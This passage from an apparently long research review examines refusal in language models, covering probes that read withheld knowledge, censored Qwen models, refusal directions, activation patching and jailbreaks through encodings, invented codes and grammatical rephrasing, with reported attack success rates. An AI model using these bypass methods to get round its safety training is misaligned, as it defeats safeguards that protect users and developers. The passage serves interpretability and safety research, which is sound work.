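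The neutral sentence does remove one serious confound, which is easiest to see in a study that didn't use such a sentence. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked whether a concept stays in the hidden states when a prompt forbids the model to mention it. The title refers to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Using 17 concepts and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" with versions that asked the model to include a white bear or forbade it to mention one.

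With hidden states averaged over the whole prompt, the probe's score for the concept was 0.16 when the prompt left it out, 0.79 when the prompt forbade it and 0.76 when the prompt asked for it. These scores come from the first layer, where a hidden state may carry little more than the identity of a word. The words "white bear" appear in the prompt that forbids the concept but not in the one that leaves it out, so a probe could separate the two even if the model had done nothing with the concept.

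Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated this and added prompts that forbid a concept by describing it, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions, without naming the animal. The concept was still readable, so the probe was not just detecting a word. The gap over the plain prompts was largest in the last layer, at 0.53. But the description still puts the concept into the prompt, and a model that can process English would represent a polar bear after reading it. The experiment is good evidence that forbidding a concept doesn't keep it out of a model's hidden states, but it has little bearing on whether the weights retain something that training was meant to suppress.

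Both kinds of ban reduced use of the forbidden words to zero, compared with 48% when the prompt asked for the concept. The replies were still slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies to the plain prompts were, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, when told to avoid self-harm, the model tended to write about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational because they did not change the hidden states to test whether the text would change too.

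### When the labels are facts

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of self-generated labels by using questions with known answers, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. The study tested whether models hold more facts than they state in their answers, and did not examine refusal.

For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model, had another model mark them against the true answer, and added the true answer if it had never come up. They then measured knowledge of a question as

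K = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

and compared ways of scoring. Some used only what a user could observe, such as the probability the model gave to each answer, or its reply when asked whether an answer was right. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's hidden state for the question and the answer together. The researchers trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer, and made sure that those questions did not give away facts in the test.

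One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct and four wrong candidate answers, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the model's probabilities placed the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, compared with five when the model was asked to check each answer and all eight when the probe was used.

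Across the three models tested, the probe measured an average of 40% more knowledge than the best observable method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A gap between what a probe reads and what a model writes is normal even when the model is trying to answer, so when a probe outperforms a refusing model, refusal training may not account for the whole difference. A probe may also recognise a correct answer without being able to supply one. Using the probe to choose among a model's own samples raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Accuracy reached 32% when the researchers added the correct answer to the samples, which someone who doesn't know the answer can't do.

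### Models trained to withhold political facts

Chinese open models provide examples of true facts that a developer trained a model to conceal, which the IQ questions and the Volvo bus do not. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly.

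That mixture is common, so a refusal rate alone understates how much models withhold. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) queried 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They classified outright refusal as "hard censorship" and selective omission as "soft censorship."

Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain, which they drew from an uncensored model and verified with a second one. They then trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to the censored subjects. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. These probes could separate truthful from untruthful replies about the censored subjects. They did nearly as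 well as prompting the model to judge its own reply for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one.

The probe detects something about truthfulness, since none of its training examples covered the history of Tiananmen Square. But the researchers chose its wording and layer partly based on its performance on ten censored questions set aside for tuning, so the test of whether it transfers to censored questions was not completely blind. The probe may also respond to a model's evasive writing style rather than to the truth of each claim. It flags a reply as false without giving the correct answer.

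To recover the content itself, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with Chinese politics. The share of facts that the 8-billion-parameter model stated correctly over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have had most of them already. A model with no knowledge of the events would have guessed some facts correctly, such as candles being a symbol of remembrance, but guessing could hardly account for a rise of 47 percentage points.

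I would not read too much into the starting figure of 26%, because the researchers deliberately preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. If a model always refuses a question, the knowledge behind the refusal might be harder or easier to reach. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the effect comes from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Two methods that needed only a prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. No method eliminated false answers.

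### Blocked answers and wrong answers

A refusal can hide a wrong answer as well as a right one. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested 26 models on 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, and compared the models' answers with those of the people surveyed. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

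They did not train a probe to read the refused answers. At the point where a model began to refuse, they took the probabilities it gave to the valid survey options as its next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the average answer. They scored it as

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

On a scale from 1 to 4, a model answer of 2.6 against a survey average of 3.2 scores 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

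On the sensitive questions, answers read from the models' internal states at the moment of refusal scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The pattern held for 19 of the 23 aligned models. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the models had often formed an accurate answer and then blocked it.

The difference is small, and the scoring may account for some of it. Suppose that 10, 20, 30 and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4, for an average of 3.0. A model with no information about the region that spreads its probability evenly has an average answer of 2.5 and scores 0.83. A model that replies "4", the most popular option, scores 0.67. Spreading probability across the options therefore raises the score in this example, and a refusing model's leftover probabilities may simply be more spread out than a committed answer. The researchers also compared whole distributions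 and found the refused ones closer to the survey data, but in this example the even spread would score better on that comparison too. Testing a control model with no knowledge of the region would help show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

Zahraei and colleagues also report that the reading for a single question can shift when they reverse or relabel the options, so they rely only on averages. When they used ratings from other models to widen the sensitive set to 222 questions, the gap in average score disappeared. They take this to mean that blocking is confined to the subjects that safety training targets. The original gap could also have depended on which 29 questions they chose.

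The paper's grouping of the 29 questions is more useful than the average. It classes 11 as blocked, because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they did answer. On another 9, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily, but both their answers and their internal states were wrong about what people in the region think. Removing refusals would not help with these, because models were not refusing them and had no accurate answer to recover. The remaining 9 needed no correction.

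As the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then to 36%. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. This also suggests that the underlying knowledge remained, since accuracy would probably have fallen if training had been damaging it, although the set of questions the model answered was also changing.

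These findings are observational, so they don't show whether the internal answer is connected to the reply. Zahraei and colleagues tested this in one model by pairing a country for which it answered a question with a country for which it refused the same question. Copying hidden states from the answered run into the refused run changed the decision from refusing to answering in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the opposite direction changed it from answering to refusing in 7 of 48. The test covered only 8 of the 29 sensitive questions, because most of the others did not produce both answers and refusals across countries.

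## Releasing a withheld answer and restoring a refusal

Zahraei and colleagues copied hidden states between runs of a model and turned refusals into answers far more often than answers into refusals. An ordinary switch would flip equally easily in both directions, yet much of the research on refusal describes something close to a switch inside the model. If such a switch exists and a small change can flip it, refusal gives little protection against anyone who has the model's weights.

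### A direction that controls refusal

A hidden state is a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that strongly affected refusal. When the researchers erased this direction from the hidden states, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it was unable to provide the information and that yoga could be dangerous.

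Erasing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities, which supports the premise that a model can lose its refusals without losing what it knows. The main exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The researchers altered a model's hidden states at only one layer to make it refuse, but at every layer to stop it from refusing.

### Several directions and several kinds of refusal

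Later work found more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for whole regions in which every direction affects refusal. These regions are cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

of N basic directions b. All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

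Two refusal directions at right angles to each other may still be parts of one mechanism. Wollschläger's team found that erasing one such direction also weakened another, because later layers mix the two. So they looked for directions that could each be erased without changing the others, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, which suggests that the model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

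Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made three models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

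Removing refusals depended much more on the choice of direction than adding them did. In Llama-3-8B, erasing a direction built from one kind of refusal stopped between 14 and 39% of refusals in a mixed set, while erasing one built from all 11 kinds stopped 69.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, no direction built from one kind stopped more than 14.1%, and the combined direction stopped 81.1%. Here too, adding refusals was easier than removing them.

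A model may also refuse because its prompt tells it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), two small models refused harmful requests because of their safety training, and refused everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, when instructed to. A single direction was enough to induce or stop the refusals that came from safety training. Erasing that direction had little effect on the instructed refusals, and even sets of five directions built from general examples of refusing did not control them reliably. Experiments on instructed refusals may therefore be weak evidence about trained ones.

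Models may represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction in a model's hidden states for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. A jailbreak can stop the refusal while the hidden states still represent the request as harmful.

### Copying states from one run into another

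Adding a direction shifts the hidden states the same way for every prompt. Activation patching is more specific, because it copies only selected hidden states from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its hidden states, then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replaces some of the states with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely than "Rome". If it has, the copied states carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

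Heimersheim and Nanda warn that copying states from one run into another often gives different results from copying them in the opposite direction. Suppose a model refuses only if three positions in the prompt all carry a refusing state (an AND gate). Copying an answering state into any one position breaks the refusal, but copying a refusing state into one position of an answering run does nothing, because the other two positions still carry answering states. If a refusing state at any one position were enough, copying in a single refusing state would cause a refusal, and copying a single answering state into a run with three refusing states would do nothing. Such asymmetries are a common result of how components combine, so we shouldn't be surprised to find one in refusal.

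### The two-option experiment

Liu and colleagues, whose probe read a withheld answer perfectly, used patching to test whether refusal works like a switch. They gave the model harmless questions with two options, such as whether the capital of Australia is (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney. In the answering run, they told the model to reply with only the letter. In the refusing run, they told it to withhold the answer to the same question for safety reasons and write only the word REFUSE. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other.

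Answer release means copying states from the answering run into the refusing run. Refusal restoration means copying them the other way. The researchers measured three outcomes:

- whether a probe can read the answer from the hidden states;
- whether the model still favours the correct letter over the wrong one when it is about to reply, which they call the A/B readout;
- what the model writes, counting a correct answer if the reply begins with the right letter and a refusal if it contains a word such as "refuse" or "sorry".

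A model can stop favouring the correct answer's letter without writing a refusal. A study that measured only whether the model stopped favouring it would wrongly count this as restored refusal.

In Alibaba's 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, copying the state at the last position of the prompt was enough to release the withheld answer. At every layer from 16 to 26, the readout favoured the correct letter on all questions, a score of 1.00. The reverse patch, meant to restore the refusal, gave a score of 0.50. When the model wrote out its reply, the release patch at layers 22 and 26 produced the correct letter every time, but the reverse patch produced no refusals at any of the three layers tested.

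Copying more positions changed the result of restoring a refusal. The table shows the share of replies that were correct answers and the share that contained a refusal.

| Final positions copied | Layer 16: answers | Layer 16: refusals | Layer 22: answers | Layer 22: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
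| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that releasing an answer takes a local change, while restoring a refusal takes changes at several positions. The first three rows for layer 16 fit that conclusion but would also fit an AND gate. The fourth row fits neither, because copying one more position brought back every answer and removed every refusal. They interpret this as interference between positions but did not test all the combinations that might explain it.

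The comparison also depends on the layer. At layer 16, release with two positions produced correct answers half the time, and three positions were needed to raise that rate to 1.00. Three positions also restored refusals in 84% of replies. Release and restoration are therefore fairly close at layer 16, while release has a clear advantage at layers 22 and 26.

The extra positions hold tokens that the chat program inserts to open the model's reply, not words such as "withhold" or "safety". The researchers could not trace the effect to a small component. Copying the full hidden state worked, but copying only the attention output, only the MLP output, or any one of 84 attention heads (parallel units that move information between tokens) had no effect in either direction.

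That result doesn't rule out an important role for a few heads. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) studied political censorship and harmful requests in three other small models, and found a "gate" in the middle layers that triggers refusal and later heads that strengthen the signal. Disabling the gate weakened most of the later heads tested, but the gate alone was not enough to cause refusal. Redundancy can also hide a component's influence. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that when several components carry the same signal, copying one can flip an output even though removing that component changes nothing.

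### What a readout of 0.50 means

The gap between 1.00 and 0.50 is the paper's main measure of asymmetry. The readout only records which of the two letters the model favours. The correct answer is A as often as B, so a model with no preference for the correct answer scores 0.50. An appendix gives unpatched scores of 1.00 for the answering run and 0.50 for the refusing run.

The reverse patch copies a state from the refusing run into the answering run. This lowered the readout from 1.00 to 0.50, which means the model went from favouring the correct letter on all 100 questions to favouring it on 50, the same as in the refusing run. By this measure, the reverse patch fully suppressed the answer, and both patches moved the receiving run all the way to the level of the other.

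Liu and colleagues interpret the same figure as a failure to restore suppression. They report a "locality gap" of 0.50 (1.00 minus 0.50) in favour of release. But a perfect switch would produce the same gap, because the two unpatched runs already differ by 0.50. They also report in the appendix that the reverse patch shifted the difference between the two letters' scores towards suppression, which is further evidence that the patch had an effect.

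The evidence for an asymmetry must therefore come from what the model wrote. At layer 26, the one-position reverse patch reduced correct answers to 0.00 but produced no refusals. Liu and colleagues are right to distinguish stopping the model from answering from making it refuse, and this distinction is the best-supported part of their argument.

### How much a late patch copies

By layer 26 of 28, a model has largely chosen its next token, so copying the state at the last position comes close to copying that choice. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, traced this choice through two other models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen3-8B. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, a late state from its answering run already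 contains the letter.

This could account for much of the difference between release and restoration. A correct answer in this task is one letter, so a patch that controls the first token can supply all of it. A refusal is longer, and even the single word REFUSE may take several tokens. After the first token, the model goes back to following a prompt that asked for A or B. The release results show the same limit, since half of the replies that began with the correct letter at layers 22 and 26 also contained a refusal word. The patch seems to have controlled the start of these replies before the original instruction took effect again.

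The multiple-choice format may also make refusals harder to restore. Epifantsev and colleagues found that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that most favoured the answer letters, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from below 1% to about 5%. The effect is small, but it suggests that asking for one of two letters already biases the model towards answering.

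Another problem is the word "release", which implies that the refusing run already contained the answer. The patch copies in a state from a run that was about to give the answer. If that state contained "A", it could make the refusing run output "A" even if that run had no information about Australia. Since both runs in a pair use the same question, the result doesn't show which run supplied the letter. Pairing different questions would help distinguish them. If the correct option were A in the answering run and B in the refusing run, a reply of "A" would mean that the patch had imported the answer.

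*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that when a patch changes a model's output, it is one sufficient way to change it, and there may be others. So releasing a withheld answer by patching one position does not show that the refusal was stored there.

### Removing the average difference

Another experiment gives better evidence that the refusing run held the answer. For each pair, Liu and colleagues subtracted the answering state from the refusing state, and they averaged the differences. In Qwen2.5-7B they used 256 pairs built from 114 questions and four wordings of the refusal instruction. The individual differences were very similar, with about 85% of their total squared length along the average direction at layer 16, 84% at layer 22 and 89% at layer 26.

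The average is the same for every question, so it contains no information about whether the answer to a particular one is A or B. At suitable settings, removing it from the refusing runs lowered the refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.00 and raised the rate of correct answers from 0.00 to 1.00. With equal numbers of As and Bs, a model that always wrote the same letter would have scored 0.50, so the correct answers must have come from the refusing runs themselves. This is a simple form of suppressed knowledge, though the instruction to withhold it came from the prompt rather than from training.

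To test the reverse, the researchers started from an answering run and computed

new state = answering state + λ × average difference

where λ sets the strength. At layer 16, λ = 0.5 was enough to reduce correct answers from 100% to 0%. Refusals reached 84% only at λ = 2, which is twice the average difference between real runs and may produce states that no ordinary prompt would. Stopping the answer again took a smaller change than producing a refusal.

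These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who could not reliably control instructed refusals with five directions. Liu and colleagues succeeded by removing the average difference, and they tested one of the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B. But Wang's team built their directions from varied refusals to many kinds of request. The average difference comes from near-identical prompts that all call for the same word, REFUSE, so it may represent an instruction to write that word better than it represents refusal.

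### Other models

The researchers repeated the patching and average-difference tests on six more models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. The table gives the best results that Liu and colleagues report for written replies.

| Model | Answers after one-position release | Refusals after one-position restoration | Answers after removing the average difference | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
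| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Refusals at high strength |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | Refusals at layer 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Refusals at layer 16 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No clear refusals |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No clear refusals |

Outside the larger Qwen models, one position always released the answer and rarely or never restored a refusal. The average difference had less consistent effects. Adding it produced refusals in Llama and Mistral, but only at some of the layers tested. Removing it gave Mistral a score of 0.50, which is no better than writing the same letter every time, so this is weak evidence that the model's own answer came back.

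In the two larger Qwen models, adding or removing the average difference did nothing, although it accounted for 72 to 91% of the variation between paired states. The researchers infer that a clear pattern in the hidden states need not give control over behaviour. That is true in general, but the choice of layers weakens this example. They tested layers 16, 22 and 26, which are late in a 28-layer model but well before the midpoint of the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model. Copying whole states at those layers also did nothing in that model, so a single direction taken from those states would not be expected to do more. When the researchers moved the patches to layers 40 to 58, release scored 1.00 on the readout, but they did not report an average-difference test at that depth.

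Other evidence suggests that larger Qwen models have usable refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that controlled trained refusals in Qwen2.5-14B, the smaller of the two models in which Liu and colleagues' average-difference direction failed. They also observed that most directions estimated by averaging in the Qwen2.5 family had large side effects, and that directions found by optimisation worked better. Liu and colleagues' direction may therefore have failed because of how they estimated it, where they applied it, or the difference between instructed and trained refusal.

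The hidden-state scores for the other models are hard to interpret. The paper gives most of them a restoration readout of 0.00. This could be the share of questions on which the model favours the correct letter, which would mean the patch suppressed answers completely, or the share on which the patch succeeded, which would mean it never worked. The paper describes Llama's 0.00 as "below target baseline", which fits the first meaning, but its account of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen fits the second. Two tables also give different figures for how often Llama still wrote the correct answer after the reverse patch, 0.00 in one and 0.664 in the other.

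### Whether the asymmetry is specific to refusal

Any instruction that overrides the obvious answer might produce the same asymmetry. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the refusal instruction with one telling the model to give the wrong letter. Both directions then scored 1.00 on the readout, so the researchers concluded that the asymmetry is specific to refusal.

The patch may have worked equally well in both cases despite the different scores, because a complete transfer does not score the same in each. A run told to give the wrong letter favours that letter on every question, so a complete transfer scores 1.00. A refusing run favours neither letter reliably, so a complete transfer scores 0.50.

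The written replies do differ, because the reverse patch always restored the wrong letter and never a refusal. But the wrong letter belongs to the same two-letter set as the correct one, and the receiving prompt already requires a letter from that set, while nothing in it suggests the word REFUSE. A fairer control would use some other word outside the set.

The researchers ran such controls with the targets C, PASS, NONE and SKIP, both with and without a safety reason. One-position release gave the correct answer every time at layers 22 and 26, as it had for refusal, and the result held for the targets they retested with randomly sampled replies. But they report only release for these targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying states the other way would make an answering run write PASS. If it didn't, the difficulty would lie in moving a model to a word its prompt doesn't offer,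 and refusal would be one example among many. An instruction to write REFUSE for safety reasons has the same structure as one to write PASS for safety reasons.

Another control used whole sentences that began with A or B. The reverse patch restored the exact sentence required by the override in every case, while release restored the exact original sentence in only 17% of cases. Restoration can therefore be easier than release, even when the reply is several words long. But both prompts specified the same reply format, so the receiving run already had guidance on how to continue. A run that is answering has no such guidance for producing a refusal.

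### Refusals of harmful requests

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to ordinary refusal. It used harmful requests for speeches, social media threads and blog posts. From 108 candidate pairs, they kept the 66 in which Qwen2.5-7B reliably refused in one run and did what the prompt asked in the other. Release led the model to carry out the request in 64% of cases at layer 16, 62% at layer 22 and 59% at layer 26. Restoration produced refusals in 45%, 2% and 0% of cases at the same layers.

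This is the paper's strongest evidence for an asymmetry beyond the two-letter task, because the replies are free text and the measure does not compare letters. It also agrees with the result from Zahraei and colleagues. The difference is modest at layer 16 and large only in later layers, where a patch can affect less of the rest of the reply. One possible reason is that the first word of a speech commits the model to writing one, while "I" could begin either a speech or a refusal.

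The sample limits how far the result generalizes. Forty of the 66 cases were speeches and only six were blog posts, and the researchers excluded emails and articles because the model did not consistently refuse to write them. An expanded set of 283 cases gave an average gap of 0.66 across the later layers, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.72, but 253 of those cases were speeches. The other 30 were threads, for which the interval was 0.12 to 0.43. The effect had the same direction in both groups, but its size depended on what the model was writing.

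### Locality and the cost of training

In several models, changing one late position in a single run makes the model begin with a correct answer but doesn't make it write a refusal. Releasing an answer therefore takes a smaller change than restoring a refusal when we count positions, but adding a refusal was simpler when measured by the number of layers changed or the choice of direction. Arditi and colleagues altered every position, and they needed one layer to induce refusals and all layers to stop them. Joad and colleagues could induce refusals with almost any of their directions but needed a better-matched one to remove them.

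None of these experiments measures how many examples or training steps it takes to teach or undo a refusal. In the two-option task, the answering and refusing runs use the same weights and differ only in their prompts, with no training between them. A patch supplies a ready-made state for one run, whereas fine-tuning has to find weights that produce suitable states for many prompts. But fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour at every layer and position at once, so a refusal that takes patches at three positions to restore might still take very few examples to train.

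Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause the asymmetry by spreading refusal across many positions while leaving the representation of the answer mostly intact. They propose comparing two versions of the same base model, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one with reinforcement learning as well, but have not done so. The comparison could show which kind of training spreads refusal more widely. To learn whether releasing an answer or restoring a refusal takes less training, researchers would also have to count the examples each one needs.

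## Why refusals cover fewer situations than knowledge does

Patching requires access to a model's hidden states. Someone who can only write prompts may get past a refusal more simply, by asking in a form that the model understands but its refusal training did not cover. Whether this works depends on how widely the refusals generalise compared with the knowledge, not on how small an internal change can flip one reply.

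### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the gap between what a model knows and what it refuses to mismatched generalisation, an explanation researchers still use. Pretraining data is so much larger and more varied than safety data that a model learns many abilities the safety examples never cover, such as reading unusual text formats. When a request arrives in one of these formats, the model can understand and answer it but hasn't been trained to refuse it.

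Wei and colleagues rewrote 32 harmful requests in a common text encoding and sent them to two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could decode them and gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because safety training must also cover each new ability.

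The explanation was hard to check in 2023 because OpenAI kept its safety data private and outsiders could not confirm that the encoding was missing from it. The two models also differ in much more than their ability to read the encoding. A better test needs a form of writing that is absent from every model's training data.

### Requests in an invented code

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) invented codes that rewrite text by a fixed, reversible rule, so the meaning survives but the result looks like no natural language. Models could not use these codes at first. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored zero on transformed questions. The researchers taught each model the code, either by fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. They then gave it the same questions in plain and transformed text, decoded its replies, and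 measured how often it solved ordinary problems and how often it answered harmful requests.

The table gives percentages for the five fine-tuned models, with 100 questions in each test.

| Model | Maths solved, plain | Maths solved, transformed | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 54.7 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
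| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0 | 88.0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 54.0 | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 67.0 |

In the first three models, the ability to do maths carried over to the code, but most refusals did not. Mistral already answered most harmful requests in plain text, so it had few refusals to lose. Qwen lost nearly all its ability to do maths but kept most of its score on science questions.

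These figures probably overstate the difference in generalisation, because the fine-tuning data for all five models included some harmful examples written in the code, which may have taught the models to comply with coded requests. A version of Llama that learned the code from harmless text alone provides a cleaner test. It gave harmful answers to 1.7% of plain requests and 40.3% of transformed ones, while its maths scores were 67.0 and 64.3 respectively. But if every coded request in its training data came with a helpful answer, the model may have learned that coded requests always get one. Training it to refuse a single subject in the code, and then testing other subjects, would help to show whether refusals don't generalise to coded requests or the new training had discouraged them.

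The gap still appeared when models learned only from examples in the prompt, which doesn't change their weights. Harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% in Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini lost at most 7.3 points on any of three ability tests. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider's filters and a model's reasoning about the request can reduce the effect, so the difference between these two products may be due to those filters as much as to the models themselves.

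The two kinds of score also measure different things. A maths answer has to be correct, whereas a reply counts as harmful if a judge finds it unsafe. When the researchers corrupted the code by inserting extra characters, Llama solved only 10% of the maths problems but still gave harmful answers to 60.7% of the requests. Those answers may well be poor, so the study is good evidence that refusals fail in the code but weaker evidence that the model reveals accurate suppressed knowledge.

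The gap extends beyond refusals. When the questions were in code, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong, rose from 52.0% to 68.7% in Gemini and from 56.0% to 70.3% in GPT-4.1 mini. On questions about people where the text gives too little information to decide, the share of answers that matched a stereotype rose from 2.0% to 15.7% in Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% in GPT-4.1 mini. Li and colleagues interpret all three results as signs of one general weakness of alignment. However, part of the rise might come from confusion. A model that follows a question less well may rely more on the user's opinion, and one that picked at random among three options would match the stereotype a third of the time. This explanation is less likely for Gemini, whose ability scores barely changed, but the researchers would have to measure comprehension on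 the same questions to rule it out.

### Grammar as a condition for refusing

Refusals can also depend on grammar in ordinary English. "Name the capital of Australia" is a command, while "What is the capital of Australia?" asks for the same information as a question. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands and produced seven other grammatical versions of each. They tried every version ten times on each of 16 open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a failure if any of the ten replies was harmful.

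Every model failed more often on requests phrased in its worst grammatical form than on commands, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. Picking the worst of several forms would produce some increase by chance alone, so the researchers resampled the requests and picked the worst form again each time. The increase held for all 16 models. It was bigger for the larger model than the smaller one in three of the eight model families, which only partly supports the concern that scale makes mismatched generalisation worse.

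A model might fail in this way because it doesn't notice the harm in a differently worded request. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell harmful commands from similar harmless ones, then tested it on requests in other grammatical forms. It was right about 70% of the time in every form, compared with 50% for guessing, so grammar made little difference to its accuracy. They conclude that the models' recognition of harm stays intact, but the probe's error rate of about 30% makes that conclusion harder to support.

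To test causation, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a large set of features, few of which are active for any one prompt. They searched the early layers of Gemma-2-2B for features that were more active for commands and that would strengthen the refusal direction in a later layer. Amplifying one such feature, whose label described imperative verbs, made the model refuse all 97 of the non-imperative harmful requests that it had previously answered. Amplifying three random features instead caused refusals 18% of the time on average.

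The same change also made the model refuse 49 to 66% of the harmless look-alike requests it had been answering. Weakening the feature in harmful commands stopped refusals in 23% of cases by the broader count, but only 8% of the replies contained anything harmful. Klerings and colleagues compare refusal to a soft AND gate that needs both a harmful subject and a commanding form. A request that is only partly a command can still trigger a refusal if the harm is plain enough, which is consistent with models refusing many harmful questions.

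The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose this feature for pushing towards refusal and set its strength high enough to carry the refusal signal past the usual threshold. The random features had to meet neither condition. A fairer comparison would use features that push equally hard towards refusal but are unrelated to grammar. Without it, the experiment shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not how much of the natural difference between commands and questions it explains.

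A likely source of the problem is that most prompts in the training data end in a command rather than a question. The share was between 59 and 87% in three public collections of post-training data, and above 80% in each stage of Olmo 3's data. A model that learns to refuse mostly from commands could easily treat the command form as part of the reason to refuse.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

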